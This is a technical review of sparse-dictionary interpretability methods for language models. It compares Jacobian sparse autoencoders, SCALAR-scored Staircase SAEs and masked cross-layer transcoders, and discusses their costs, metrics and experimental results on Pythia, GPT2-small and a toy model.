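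Farnik and colleagues speculate that better results would require tuning λ separately for each layer. Fillingham and colleagues did this for a toy transformer with four layers and 216,000 parameters. At each layer, they trained pairs with 12 nonzero values of λ and kept the pair that scored best on their measure of connection sparsity. The chosen values ranged from 0.0012 to 0.0033, but they are not directly comparable with a λ of 0.5 or 1, because the loss in *SCALAR* does not divide the penalty by k².

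To measure the compute required, Farnik and colleagues trained ten JSAE pairs and ten standard SAEs for Pythia-70m, on 100 million tokens each. On an RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card, a pair took 72 minutes on average and a standard SAE took 33, with standard deviations below 30 seconds.

The paper describes a JSAE pair as taking about twice as long to train as one SAE. But connecting an MLP's input to its output requires two SAEs anyway, and training two standard ones would take 66 minutes. The JSAE pair takes only 6 minutes more, or about 9 percent. The time added by the penalty itself may be somewhat higher, because a pair can get both sets of activations from a single run of the language model, while SAEs trained separately may need a run each. If they do, the 66 minutes overestimates the time that the two SAEs themselves require.

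The 9 percent figure also applies to only one small model and one value of k. Compute for the first two matrix multiplications grows in proportion to k, and compute for the third grows with k². Adding inactive latents doesn't enlarge these multiplications but makes the SAEs take more compute to train, so the penalty should account for a smaller share of training compute in wider dictionaries.

### How a JSAE differs from a transcoder

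Transcoders and Jacobian sparse autoencoders (JSAEs) are both meant to make an MLP easier to understand. A transcoder replaces the MLP's neurons with sparse latents, while a JSAE keeps the original MLP between two sets of sparse latents.

A transcoder latent shows, as Farnik and colleagues put it, that the MLP does some computation related to a concept, whereas a JSAE is meant to show that the MLP computed a particular output feature from only a few particular input features.

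A JSAE's Jacobian is more faithful to the MLP than a transcoder is, because it uses the language model's own W_1 and W_2. A transcoder learns new weights, so it could match the MLP's outputs through a different computation. But the JSAE's two dictionaries are also learned, and if the input SAE leaves out part of x, the Jacobian cannot show what the MLP does with that part.

Direct connections between transcoders have fixed virtual weights, which is an advantage over JSAEs. The JSAE penalty can reduce the number of connections to study, but each one may still vary with the text, so the problem with the Polish surname latent remains.

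Farnik and colleagues argue that JSAEs and transcoders address such different questions that a meaningful quantitative comparison would need extensive further work. A reader of *[PAPER] Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* disagreed, arguing that both methods find interpretable circuits, and wanted to see how those circuits differ. A limited comparison seems possible. Researchers could build a circuit for the same behaviour with each method and count the edges needed to preserve the same share of that behaviour. The counts would need careful interpretation, because an edge in a JSAE passes through the whole MLP, while an edge between transcoders is a direct link through the residual stream.

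### Normalisation and the residual stream

The function f covers only the MLP. It leaves out the normalisation step before the MLP and the addition of the MLP's output to the residual stream. Fillingham and colleagues extend the formula to include both. If h is a normalisation function that acts on each entry of the vector separately, the Jacobian becomes

J = W_y^enc(active) (I + W_2 diag(φ′(z)) W_1 diag(h′(x̂))) W_x^dec(active)

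where the MLP now receives h(x̂). The identity matrix I represents the route around the MLP. It contributes W_y^enc W_x^dec, which is the virtual weight between the two latents.

Most models in the GPT-2 style use LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation, so every output entry depends on every input entry. With LayerNorm, GPT2-small would need a 768 × 768 table of derivatives for each of its 1,024 tokens, or about 600 million entries. Fillingham and colleagues considered this too large to use in training, so they fine-tuned their toy model to use DynamicTanh instead, which applies a scaled tanh function to each entry separately.

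This workaround may be unnecessary, because the formula needs only LayerNorm's effect on the k active decoder vectors. For a decoder vector v, that effect is

(v − mean(v) − n · mean(n ⊙ v)) / σ

followed by LayerNorm's learned scaling. Here n is the normalised activation vector, σ is the standard deviation and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. With k = 32, this gives about 25,000 numbers per token instead of about 590,000.

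It is still unclear how well the extended formula works in training, because Fillingham and colleagues report scores for JSAEs only across the MLP layer itself. Attention is harder because each output can depend on every earlier token.

### Gated MLPs

Most recent language models use a different type of MLP from the one in Farnik and colleagues' derivation. *Prox* (2026) identifies SwiGLU as the most widely used version and lists Qwen3, Llama-3 and Mistral among the models that have it. A SwiGLU layer multiplies two sets of values together:

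y = W_down (SiLU(g) ⊙ u), with g = W_gate x and u = W_up x

SiLU is another smooth function similar to ReLU. For each neuron, the gate value g controls how much of u passes through.

A change in the input can now act through either g or u, so the derivative has two terms, which *Spike No More* (2023) works out for a different purpose. Placing them between the two SAEs gives

J = W_y^enc(active) W_down [diag(u ⊙ SiLU′(g)) W_gate + diag(SiLU(g)) W_up] W_x^dec(active)

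This needs only four matrix multiplications instead of three, which supports Farnik and colleagues' expectation that the extension would be fairly easy.

Jacobian sparse autoencoders may be harder to use well on gated MLPs, because derivatives at a single point may be a poorer guide to larger changes there, even when no neuron switches on or off. For example, a simplified gated neuron that uses ReLU instead of SiLU outputs ReLU(g) × u. With g = 2 and u = 3, its output is 6, and the output's slope is 3 with respect to g and 2 with respect to u. If the input doubles, g and u become 4 and 6, and both slopes double as well. The slope of an ordinary ReLU neuron would stay at 1 while the neuron stayed on.

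A commenter on *[PAPER] Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* suggested that the extra flexibility of gated MLPs might prevent both JSAEs and transcoders from finding sparse connections, citing evidence that transcoders perform worse on these layers. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a JSAE for a gated MLP, so it is unknown whether the method works on the kind of layer most current language models use.

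## What the Jacobian penalty achieved, and an independent test of it (2025)

Training with the Jacobian penalty greatly reduces the number of large derivatives between active latents, and Farnik and colleagues found that a moderate penalty worsens reconstruction only slightly. They tested the method on three Pythia models, with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. In November 2025, Fillingham and colleagues tested it on a much smaller model by deleting connections and measuring how much the model's predictions changed. JSAEs did better than ordinary TopK SAEs at two of the model's four layers and worse at the other two.

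### Counting large derivatives

Farnik and colleagues trained JSAEs and standard SAEs with k = 32 on the same layers and counted the Jacobian entries whose absolute value exceeded small thresholds such as 0.01. They used 10 million tokens from C4, a web text dataset not used in training. With 1,024 pairs of active latents per token, this gave 10.24 billion entries for each kind of SAE. The JSAEs had far fewer large entries at layer 15 of Pythia-410m, layer 7 of Pythia-160m and layer 3 of Pythia-70m.

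Any such count depends on the threshold. In *Sparsely-connected Cross-layer Transcoders*, Drori gives this as a reason to prefer a method that removes connections exactly, since building a circuit then requires no cutoff.

Derivatives also differ in size between models, so counts based on the 0.01 cutoff are useful for comparing two kinds of SAE on the same layer, but not for comparing models. In a separate sample of C4, Farnik and colleagues calculated the mean absolute derivative for each pair of latents in a JSAE. Averaged over pairs, it was 0.0133 for the layer in Pythia-70m, 0.0072 for Pythia-160m and 0.0019 for Pythia-410m. The average is above the cutoff in the smallest model and well below it in the largest.

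A more serious problem is that the number of entries above 0.01 can fall without the Jacobian becoming any sparser. If training shrank every entry by the same factor, fewer would pass the threshold, but the proportions between strong and weak connections would stay the same. Farnik and colleagues check for this with the L_p norms of the Jacobian:

‖J‖_p = (Σ|J_ij|^p)^(1/p)

A higher p gives more weight to the largest entries. Suppose a Jacobian has one entry of 1 and ten entries of 0.1. Halving everything and removing the ten small entries have the same effect on the L1 norm, but the L4 norm tells them apart:

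| | L1 | L2 | L4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.00 | 1.05 | 1.00 |
| Every entry halved | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Ten small entries removed | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At layer 4 of Pythia-70m, the penalty made the Jacobian slightly smaller, but most of the change was an increase in sparsity. The Jacobian's low-order norms fell, while its high-order norms, which depend on a few large entries, fell much less. This is good evidence that the penalty concentrates the derivatives in fewer pairs of latents.

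### What the penalty costs

Farnik and colleagues measure the effect on the language model by replacing an activation vector with its reconstruction and calculating a cross-entropy loss score. The score is one minus loss recovered, with zero ablation as the worst case, so lower is better. The paper also defines explained variance as the squared error divided by the variance, which is the opposite of the term's usual meaning and the same as the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU). The direction of both measures may therefore differ from that in other papers.

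When λ is small, JSAEs perform much like standard SAEs. When it exceeds about 1, reconstruction and the language model's predictions both get worse. Farnik and colleagues found a useful range in between, with a far sparser Jacobian and only slightly worse cross-entropy. The best value was about 0.5 at layer 15 of Pythia-410m and about 1 at layer 3 of Pythia-70m. These values may not suit other layers. When the researchers used λ = 1 at every layer, JSAEs generally performed worse in the middle layers than in the early and late ones.

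Almost all the damage from a larger λ is to the output SAE, and Farnik and colleagues leave the reason open. The reason may be that the output SAE can lower the penalty more easily. The input SAE affects the Jacobian through its decoder vectors, which can change direction but have a fixed length of 1. The output SAE affects it through its encoder vectors, which can also change length. If the encoder shrinks by 5 percent, its latents and every entry of the Jacobian shrink by about 5 percent too. The extra reconstruction error grows only with the square of the change, so it is about 0.25 percent of the size of the reconstructed signal. A little shrinkage therefore adds very little error, and a larger λ makes more of it worthwhile. The slight overall fall in the norms is consistent with this explanation, but nobody appears to have tested it directly.

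This imbalance affects the trade-off curves, which average the two SAEs' cross-entropy scores. If the output SAE's score went from 0.05 to 0.15 while the input SAE's stayed at 0.05, the average would rise only to 0.10. Each score also comes from replacing one activation vector at a time, so neither measures how well the model performs when the input latents pass through the MLP and produce the output latents, which is the computation the Jacobian describes.

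Dictionary width and k also involve trade-offs. At layer 3 of Pythia-70m, wider dictionaries reconstructed better, but the number of dead latents (latents that never activate) grew faster in the output SAE than in the input SAE. A larger k improved reconstruction and reduced the number of dead latents, but it also allows more connections. Going from k = 32 to k = 64 raises the maximum per token from 1,024 to 4,096.

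JSAE latents seem about as easy to interpret as those of standard SAEs. Farnik and colleagues compared them using fuzzing, a version of the automated interpretability test in which the scoring model predicts whether a latent activates on highlighted tokens. The two kinds of SAE got very similar scores on all layers of Pythia-70m and all odd-numbered layers of Pythia-410m. Fuzzing tests each latent separately, so it doesn't measure whether the connections between latents make sense.

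### Networks with random weights

A penalty strong enough to create sparse connections might create them in any network, even one that had learned nothing. Farnik and colleagues tested this by replacing all the weights of a Pythia model with random values and then training SAEs and JSAEs on its activations. This untrained network had the same architecture and received the same text. If the Jacobians had become equally sparse there, the sparsity would have reflected the method more than the language model.

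At layer 15 of Pythia-410m and layer 3 of Pythia-70m, a smaller share of Jacobian entries passed each threshold in the trained network than in the random one. Standard SAEs also showed this difference, but it was modest. The Jacobian penalty produced a much larger relative improvement in the trained network than in the random network, which suggests that it finds structure that was not there before training.

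The result matters more because automated interpretability scores had failed a similar test. In an earlier paper, Heap, Lawson, Farnik and Aitchison found that standard SAEs get roughly equal scores on random and trained transformers. So the similar scores of JSAEs and standard SAEs are weak evidence that either has found the concepts the model uses. But on Neuronpedia's *SAEBench*, a collection of tests for SAEs, SAEs trained on real models generally score significantly higher than a baseline of SAEs trained on random networks. One of the tests moves latent values from the token "Tokyo" to the token "Paris" and checks whether the model changes one fact about the city while leaving the others alone. Farnik and colleagues do not report tests of this kind for JSAEs.

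The control leaves room for doubt because, like the main comparison, it measures the share of entries above fixed thresholds. If a random network has larger derivatives overall, more of them will pass 0.01 even if they are no more evenly spread. Comparing the norms could settle this, but the researchers report them only for the comparison between JSAEs and standard SAEs. Even if trained networks have sparser Jacobians on average, any particular connection in a JSAE could still be an artefact of how the two dictionaries divide up concepts.

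### Small derivatives and large effects

Because derivatives describe only small changes, a connection with a derivative near zero could still matter when its input changes a lot. To test this, Farnik and colleagues choose an active input latent j and an active output latent i on a real token, and keep the other input latents fixed. They then vary latent j from zero to 5, or to 1 above its actual value if that is higher, and record the value of latent i. If the resulting curve for a pair is a straight line, the derivative at any point predicts the whole curve.

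Of 10,000 such curves, 88 percent were straight lines. Another 10 percent had the shape of a JumpReLU, a function that is zero up to some point, jumps to a higher value and is straight from there on. Most of the remaining 2 percent curved gradually.

They also tested the derivatives' predictions directly by subtracting 1 from an input latent, a large change given that the median activation is 2.5. The derivative almost exactly predicted the size of the change in the output latent for 97.7 percent of 10 million pairs at layer 15 of Pythia-410m, and for 97.5 percent of 10,000 pairs at layer 3 of Pythia-70m.

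Most of the failures in Pythia-70m, 2.1 percent of all pairs, form a cluster in which the derivative is close to zero but the output latent changes a lot. These are mostly JumpReLU curves where the input latent was just above the jump. The output SAE's TopK rule produces such jumps. For example, an output latent might have an activation of 0.9 when the cutoff for the 32 largest is 0.85. If its derivative is 0.1, subtracting 1 from the input latent should lower the output latent to 0.8. That is below the cutoff, so TopK sets the output latent to zero, and it falls by 0.9 instead of 0.1.

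Each input latent has 32 active output latents to affect, so at a failure rate of 2.1 percent, changing one input latent by 1 would switch off about 0.7 of them on average. Removing the latent is usually a larger change than subtracting 1, so it would cross more of the jumps, and the failure rate could rise towards 10 percent, the share of curves that have a jump. The test also leaves out output latents that were inactive at the start, so it misses any that switch on. In Li's experiments on public SAEs, removing one latent usually changed which latents were active in the next SAE, which suggests that such changes are common.

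Most pairs counted in the percentages have very weak connections, and a weak connection gives a nearly flat curve, which counts as a straight line. The test is therefore a fair reply to the objection, which is about weak connections, but it provides less evidence about the strong ones that researchers would want to interpret. JSAEs also had a higher share of straight lines than standard SAEs. Farnik and colleagues conclude that the penalty makes the MLP more linear in the new latents, but weaker connections alone could produce some of the increase.

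Varying one latent at a time also misses interactions between latents. Suppose an output latent equals a × b, where a = 2 and b = 3. The output is linear in each latent when the other is fixed, so both curves pass the test. Removing either latent alone lowers the output by 6, so adding the two effects predicts a drop of 12, but removing both lowers it by only 6. Researchers usually remove many latents at once to isolate a circuit, so these results alone cannot establish that the Jacobian predicts the effect of doing so.

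### What the strongest connections look like

Farnik and colleagues also examined the 32 most strongly connected pairs of latents, ranked by mean absolute derivative, and collected short pieces of text on which each connection was active. They found the pairs generally interpretable, though they consider the problem subtle and leave a proper study to future work.

They describe five pairs from layer 15 of Pythia-410m in detail. In one, both latents activate on tokens such as "didn" and "couldn" that come just before "'t". In another, both activate on "non-". A third pair responds to parts of German names and a fourth to food service. In these four pairs, the input and output latents seem to represent the same concept, so the connection mostly shows that the MLP responds to a concept by writing something related to it. Only the fifth pair looks more like a step in a computation. Its input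 latent activates weakly on "there" and strongly on a following "may" or "would", while its output latent activates on both kinds of token.

A connection with a large derivative can still contribute little to the output latent. When a connection is linear, its contribution is roughly the derivative times the input latent's activation. For one text with "non-", the derivative is at most 0.253 and the activation at most 16.6, which gives a contribution of up to 4.2. The output latent peaks at 4.1, so that one connection could account for nearly all of its activation. For one text with "there", the derivative is at most 0.335 and the activation at most 0.57, which gives only about 0.2. The output latent peaks at 4.7, so nearly all of its activation must come from other latents or from the biases. A list of connections ranked by derivative can therefore include some that contribute little even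 on the texts where they are strongest. Ranking by contribution would probably be more useful for building circuits.

The same data give a rough idea of how much a connection varies with the text. In Pythia-410m, the average pair had a mean absolute derivative of 0.0019 and a standard deviation across tokens of 0.00065, about a third of the mean. In the two smaller models, the standard deviation was about a quarter of the mean. This variation is fairly modest and would make it reasonable to describe many pairs with a single number, but most pairs are rarely active together. In the Pythia-70m sample of 10,000 documents, half of the pairs had a nonzero derivative on three tokens or fewer, which is too few for a reliable standard deviation.

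Farnik and colleagues expected the derivative to correlate with the activations of the two latents. In a small sample from Pythia-70m, the correlations were mostly around 0.1. Such weak correlations fit the linearity results, because a linear function has the same slope however active its input latent is.

### Testing connections by deleting them

SCALAR (Sparse Connectivity Assessment of Latent Activation Relationships) measures how quickly a model's predictions deteriorate as researchers delete connections between two SAEs. Fillingham and colleagues calculate the score in four steps:

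1. They score every connection with integrated gradients, much as Bushnaq and colleagues did for the local interaction basis. Each score is the root mean square over 576 sampled activations.
2. They keep the n strongest connections and delete the rest, setting an upstream latent to zero only for the downstream latents that have lost their connection to it.
3. They put the resulting reconstruction back into the model and calculate the KL divergence between the original predictions and the new ones. KL divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and it is zero when they are identical.
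4. They repeat this for many values of n and take the area under the curve of divergence against n.

A lower score is better because it means the predictions stay closer to the original with fewer connections. Unlike the cross-entropy scores for JSAEs, this test runs the whole chain from upstream latents to downstream latents. It also deletes many connections at once, so it accounts for interactions that the one-latent tests miss.

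Most of the experiments used the four-layer toy transformer, which Fillingham and colleagues trained to predict the next character in Shakespeare's works. Each ordinary SAE had 512 latents, so a pair had 512 × 512 = 262,144 possible connections. For each pair, they tested 35 values of n on 50 prompts, which took about 100 minutes on an Apple M4 computer. The calculation is slow because it requires a separate run through part of the model for every downstream latent.

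The area under the curve is called the absolute score. Dividing it by the number of possible connections gives the relative score. Fillingham and colleagues acknowledge that both can mislead. The absolute score can favour a small dictionary in which almost everything connects to everything else. The relative score can improve just from adding latents that do nothing. For instance, adding 512 dead latents to the downstream SAE would double the number of possible connections and halve the relative score, without changing the predictions at any n.

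The score also gives little weight to circuits small enough to read. The area covers every n up to 262,144, and circuits with fewer than 1,000 connections make up 0.4 percent of that range. A method could do much better than other methods at 1,000 connections and barely improve its score.

### Jacobian SAEs under SCALAR

Fillingham and colleagues trained TopK SAEs and JSAEs on the input and output of each MLP layer. With the best nonzero λ for each layer, the scores in units of 100,000 were:

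| Layer | TopK SAEs | JSAEs | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.069 | about 7 times as high |
| 1 | 0.555 | 0.419 | 24.5% lower |
| 2 | 1.569 | 1.416 | about 10% lower |
| 3 | 1.347 | 1.536 | 14% higher |
| Total | 3.48 | 3.44 | about 1% lower |

The paper gives the overall improvement as 8.54 percent, but that figure seems to come from a unit error. Its summary table gives the scores for layers 0 and 1 in units of 10,000 and those for layers 2 and 3 in units of 100,000. Adding the printed numbers without converting them gives exactly 8.54 percent. When all the scores are in the same unit, the improvement is about 1 percent. This is smaller than the measurement uncertainty, so the test does not show an overall advantage for JSAEs. Choosing the best of 12 values of λ by the same score should, if anything, have favored JSAEs.

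The gain at layer 1 is well outside the measurement error, but the gain at layer 2 is less certain. The large percentage at layer 0 matters little because both scores are tiny. Averaged over all values of n, the KL divergence at layer 0 was about 0.004 for TopK SAEs and 0.026 for JSAEs, compared with 0.6 for TopK SAEs at layer 2. At layers 0 and 3, every nonzero λ was worse than no penalty. Fillingham and colleagues suggest they may have missed the right value of λ, or that these layers are harder to sparsify with a Jacobian penalty.

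A second version of the score compares each reduced circuit with the full circuit, in which both SAEs are in place and no connections are missing, rather than with the original model. This largely removes reconstruction error, so the score mainly measures the effect of deleting connections. At layer 2, raising λ from 0 to 0.01 lowered this score from 1.027 to 0.095, a fall of 91 percent, but raised the standard score from 1.569 to 4.027. The connections were much sparser at the higher λ, but the circuit was a much worse description of the model.

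The penalty also seems to have worked at layers 0 and 1, where the best values of λ lowered the second score by about 77 and 81 percent. At layer 3, no value lowered it. But the second score is also flawed, because a broken circuit can do very well on it. If the downstream latents hardly depended on the upstream ones, deleting every connection would change almost nothing. Results therefore still have to be compared with the original model. In that comparison, a small λ gave a gain at layers 1 and 2, but a larger one cancelled it.

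It is unclear how far this applies to Pythia. A toy model that predicts characters may have less computational structure for the penalty to find, and its normalisation step was different. Fillingham and colleagues also tested GPT2-small, but only with TopK and Staircase SAEs. Still, their results show that even when the Jacobian is sparse and each SAE reconstructs well on its own, the resulting circuit may not be simpler for the same accuracy.

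### Staircase SAEs

Fillingham and colleagues also propose the Staircase SAE, an architecture that encourages sparse connections without a penalty. Its later layers can reuse the latents of earlier layers, so a concept that persists in the residual stream can keep the same latent from layer to layer.

All the layers share one large encoder and one large decoder. The first layer's SAE has n latents, and each later SAE inherits all the latents of the one before it and adds n more. The SAE at layer i therefore uses the first i × n rows of the encoder and columns of the decoder. Each layer has its own biases, so a large negative bias can switch off an inherited latent that the layer does not need. In the researchers' experiments, these extra biases raised the number of parameters by only about 1.5 percent compared with separate SAEs of n latents.

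At any layer, about 55 to 75 percent of the SAEs' active latents were reused from earlier layers. This reuse occurred only when every layer could adjust all the latents it used. In a variant where each layer could train only its own new latents, the later layers made little use of the inherited ones, and reconstruction was worse than with ordinary SAEs.

Another advantage is that Staircase SAEs don't need a Jacobian, so they can work anywhere in the residual stream. Fillingham and colleagues report that JSAEs cannot train effectively across a whole transformer block, which includes attention as well as the MLP. They therefore compared Staircase SAEs only with TopK SAEs, first across the MLP with its normalisation and skip connection, and then across whole blocks.

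The published totals for the toy model contain the same mixture of units. In a single unit, the changes relative to TopK SAEs were:

| Part of the model | Absolute score | Relative score |
|---|---|---|
| Toy model, MLP with normalisation and residual route | 3% better | 52% better |
| Toy model, whole transformer block | 64% worse | 72% better |
| GPT2-small, MLP with normalisation and residual route | 23% worse | 39% better |

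The first two rows replace the published figures, which were 19 and 60 percent better for the MLP, and 29 percent worse and 63 percent better for whole blocks. The GPT2-small figures are unchanged.

Almost all the improvement in the relative score comes from dividing by a larger number of possible connections. Across the MLP, a Staircase pair has twice as many possible connections as a TopK pair, so its relative score would be 50 percent better even if its absolute score were the same. Across the last transformer block, it has 20 times as many. Its absolute score there was worse, at more than twice the TopK pair's, but its relative score was still 89 percent better.

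Fillingham and colleagues consider the relative score the fairer comparison because it allows for the difference in size. But someone who wants to read a circuit cares about how many connections it takes to reproduce the model's behaviour, not what fraction of all possible connections they make up. The absolute score is closer to that number, and it shows no clear benefit from the Staircase design except at the first layer, where it fell by 55 percent across the MLP and by 7 percent across the whole block.

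The shared latents do not seem harder to interpret. In a blind comparison of 1,000 latents of each kind from layer 7 of GPT2-small, human raters preferred the TopK latent 348 times and the Staircase latent 342 times, and had no preference 310 times. In the toy model, Staircase SAEs raised the loss less than ordinary SAEs with about the same number of parameters did.

The circuit results on GPT2-small are much less certain than those on the toy model. Each TopK SAE had 24,576 latents, so a pair had about 604 million possible connections. To make the calculation feasible, the researchers used only three prompts at three layers and kept at most one million connections, less than 0.2 percent of the total. If the area covers only that range, the TopK scores imply an average KL divergence between 6.1 and 8.3. With natural logarithms, a divergence of 6 means the original model gives its likely next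 tokens about 400 times the probability that the circuit does, as a geometric average. With divergences this large, both kinds of circuit have lost most of the model's behaviour, so the comparison is weak evidence about which approach would give a simpler circuit that still works.

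## Cross-layer transcoders with learned connection masks (mid-2025)

The virtual weight between two transcoder latents is the same on every text, so a table of all the virtual weights should describe how the latents interact in general. But when researchers at Anthropic tried to read such tables in March 2025, they found large weights between latents that are never active together, and mostly traced circuits one prompt at a time instead. A few months later, Jacob Drori tried to remove the unwanted weights during training. In *Sparsely-connected Cross-layer Transcoders*, he trained transcoders that learn which connections to keep and set all the others to exactly zero.

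### Interference weights

Hardly any virtual weights are zero, and even a large one has no effect if its two latents are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues show this with a latent that promotes the names of games. One of its strongest connections was with a latent for ultimate frisbee, but many of the others were with latents that had no clear relation to games.

Discarding small weights does not solve the problem, because real and interference weights can overlap in size. A cutoff would then remove some real connections and keep some interference. Olah and colleagues trained a toy network to copy 100 features through a layer with 20 dimensions. The only real connections run from each feature to its own copy, so all the other weights are interference. When they trained the network twice from different random starts, the real weights were clearly positive both times, but the interference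 weights in one network were unrelated to those in the other. In a second toy network with a more complicated circuit, real and interference weights overlapped in size. They also overlap for a language model latent for base64, a way of encoding data as text.

Ameisen and colleagues tried weighting each connection by how often its two latents are active together. For an upstream latent s and a downstream latent t, their score is

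TWERA(s → t) = V_ts × E[a_s a_t] / E[a_t]

where V_ts is the virtual weight, a_s and a_t are the activations, and E is an average over many tokens. (TWERA stands for target-weighted expected residual attribution.) The fraction is the average activation of s, counting most heavily the tokens on which t is most active. It is zero if the two are never active together. Ranked this way, many more of the game latent's connections made sense.

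But the score can make a negligible weight look important. A virtual weight of 0.01 gets a score of 0.2 if the fraction is 20, while a weight of 1 gets only 0.1 if the fraction is 0.1. Ameisen and colleagues saw many extremely small weights with high scores, which suggests the ranking depends heavily on which latents occur together.

The score also misses inhibition. If one latent reliably switches another off, the two are rarely active together, so their connection scores close to zero even though the connection matters. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* describes a latent that fires mainly on line breaks in code. Attention sends it about the same signal on line breaks as on other whitespace. Some of its most helpful inputs are strong negative weights from the other whitespace tokens, which largely prevent it from firing on those tokens.

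Another solution is to study a narrow subject. When Ameisen and colleagues kept only the latents active on simple addition problems, most of the connections were interpretable. Tracing a single prompt narrows the set of latents further. Olah and colleagues say they traced single prompts mainly to avoid interference weights.

### Two forward passes

Drori's replacement model has two dictionaries at each layer, an SAE for the attention output and a cross-layer transcoder for the MLPs. Anthropic's version had no dictionary for attention. Adding one lets the method sparsify connections through attention as well as those directly through the residual stream.

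The model can run in two ways. In the ordinary pass, each dictionary reads the language model's true activations and reconstructs its targets. In the sparsely connected pass, the dictionaries keep the same weights but no longer see the true activations. They calculate their latents from upstream latents instead:

ã_d = σ(Σ_u (M_ud ⊙ V_ud) ã_u)

Here ã_u and ã_d are the latents of an upstream and a downstream dictionary, V_ud contains the virtual weights between them, and σ is the TopK rule. The formula leaves out biases. The mask M_ud is a matrix of ones and zeros with the same shape as V_ud, and ⊙ multiplies the two entry by entry. A zero in the mask removes that connection on every text. The pass calculates the latents layer by layer, using earlier latents to calculate later ones.

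Each attention head has its own virtual weights for the connections that pass through it. The attention scores come from the original model, as in Dunefsky and colleagues' transcoder circuits, and so do the layer-norm scales. Holding both fixed makes the contributions linear. The sparsely connected pass uses nothing else from the original model's later layers.

The borrowed attention scores leave part of the computation unexplained. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt". The model predicts "Sally" because an attention head attends to whatever followed "Aunt" earlier. With fixed attention scores, a circuit shows that information came from the earlier "Sally", but not why the head attended to it. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for explaining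 attention scores through interactions between features, but Drori's replacement model does not include such a method.

Every latent also receives an unmasked input from the residual stream at the start of the model, which in Pythia depends only on the token at that position. Each latent therefore has a fixed direct input for each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary.

The sparsely connected pass would contain errors even if every mask entry were one. The first dictionaries reconstruct their targets imperfectly, so the next layer computes its latents from slightly wrong inputs and adds its own errors.

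### How training switches off a connection

Gradient descent cannot adjust a mask of ones and zeros directly, because a small change in a parameter usually leaves every entry the same and so gives no gradient. Drori therefore stores a number ℓ for each connection and converts it into a soft value between 0 and 1:

m_soft = sigmoid(ℓ)

m = 1 if m_soft > 0.5, and 0 otherwise

The forward pass uses m, so each connection is fully on or fully off. The backward pass uses a straight-through estimator, which calculates gradients as if m were m_soft, a smooth function of ℓ.

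For example, suppose a downstream latent should have a value of 2.1. A strong connection contributes 2.0 and a weak one contributes 0.1. Let m be the mask entry for the weak connection, and suppose the loss is

(2.0 + 0.1m − 2.1)² + 0.03m

where the second term is the penalty for keeping the connection. At first ℓ is 0.2, so m_soft is 0.550 and the connection is on. The squared error is zero and has no gradient, so only the penalty has an effect. With an exaggerated learning rate of 10, three training steps give:

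| Step | m_soft | m | Latent's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.550 | 1 | 2.1 |
| 1 | 0.531 | 1 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 0.513 | 1 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 0.494 | 0 | 2.0 |

The connection is now off, and the latent's value is too low by 0.1. The squared error has a gradient of 2 × (−0.1) × 0.1 = −0.02 with respect to m, which would push the entry back up. But the penalty's gradient is +0.03, so m_soft keeps falling and the connection stays off. If the weak connection had contributed 0.2 towards a target of 2.2, the error's gradient would have been −0.08, enough to switch the connection back on. (It would then keep switching off and on, because with the connection on there would again be no error to oppose the penalty. In real training, other errors remain and each step averages over many tokens.)

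This also shows how a mask can remove interference weights. If two latents are never active together, their connection never reduces the error, so the penalty eventually switches it off. A useful inhibitory connection, which a score based on joint activity would miss, can survive. If training removes it, the downstream latent fires where it should not, and the resulting error pushes the mask entry back up.

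### Why there are four losses

Each training step runs both passes and minimises

L = L_ordinary + L_sparse + 0.2 L_faithful + α L_mask

L_sparse is the reconstruction error of the sparsely connected pass, and L_mask penalises connections that are on. A larger α gives fewer connections. These two terms would be enough to train a sparse replacement, but early in training errors would build up from layer to layer, and the later dictionaries would have little useful to learn from. L_ordinary, the reconstruction error of the ordinary pass, gives every dictionary a more reliable signal because each one reads true activations in that pass.

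L_faithful keeps the sparsely connected pass close to the ordinary one. Without it, the sparse pass could learn to reproduce the model's activations using quite different latents and mechanisms. In the ordinary pass, each dictionary has only one hidden layer between the model's activations and its targets, which limits how far its computation can depart from the original model's. Drori intends the sparse connections to inherit some of that faithfulness.

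The loss encourages faithfulness but does not establish it. Drori does not report changing a latent in the original model and checking whether the effects follow the connections the mask keeps.

### Results on Pythia-70m

Drori applied the method to Pythia-70m, which has six layers and a 512-dimensional residual stream. Each dictionary had 4,096 latents, of which 16 were active on each token. He trained on 200 million tokens from the Pile, excluding its copyrighted books, and tried six values of α from 0 to 0.01.

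He measured sparsity by the median number of connections per live latent. A latent counted as live if it activated on at least one of about a million test tokens in the sparsely connected pass. As expected, allowing more connections reduced the FVU.

Drori also subtracted the FVU of ordinary dictionaries trained with the same k and number of tokens. The difference stopped shrinking as the number of connections grew, and it remained high even without masking, because reconstruction errors build up from layer to layer when the dictionaries run in sequence. Comparing the masked runs with the run at α = 0 would therefore better isolate the error caused by sparsity.

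Many latents died during training, which probably worsened reconstruction. If fewer than 12.5 percent survive, a dictionary has fewer than 512 live latents, fewer than the number of dimensions in the residual stream. The ordinary pass had about as many dead latents as the ordinary dictionaries, so Drori suspects a basic fault in his training set-up. The sparsely connected pass had even more, so sparse connections may create a further problem.

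To see what the connections look like, he examined the first three live latents in each of four dictionaries from the run with a median of about 100. Choosing them by position avoids selecting only the clearest examples. One of the 12 had no discernible pattern, and most of the others seemed interpretable.

Some connections also made sense. One latent fires in news about companies or countries, and its strongest inputs fire on country names, news outlet names and words such as "business". Another fires on biographies, especially passages about education. Its strongest inputs are similar latents, which receive input from latents for words such as "university" and "faculty".

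Other connections were less convincing. A latent for two or three of an object, as in "three apples", has a strong input that fires on "multi-", "double-" and "twin-". These terms also relate to number but occur in different contexts. Another latent fires after the letter "y", but one of its strongest inputs fires after words such as "digital" and "visual", which seem unrelated.

Drori wrote that these results had not changed his view of the approach much either way, and he doubted that they offered much more insight than the largest virtual weights of standard SAEs would. He published the work early for lack of time, so he had not made that comparison. He expected obvious gains in interpretability only for latents with fewer than about 20 connections.

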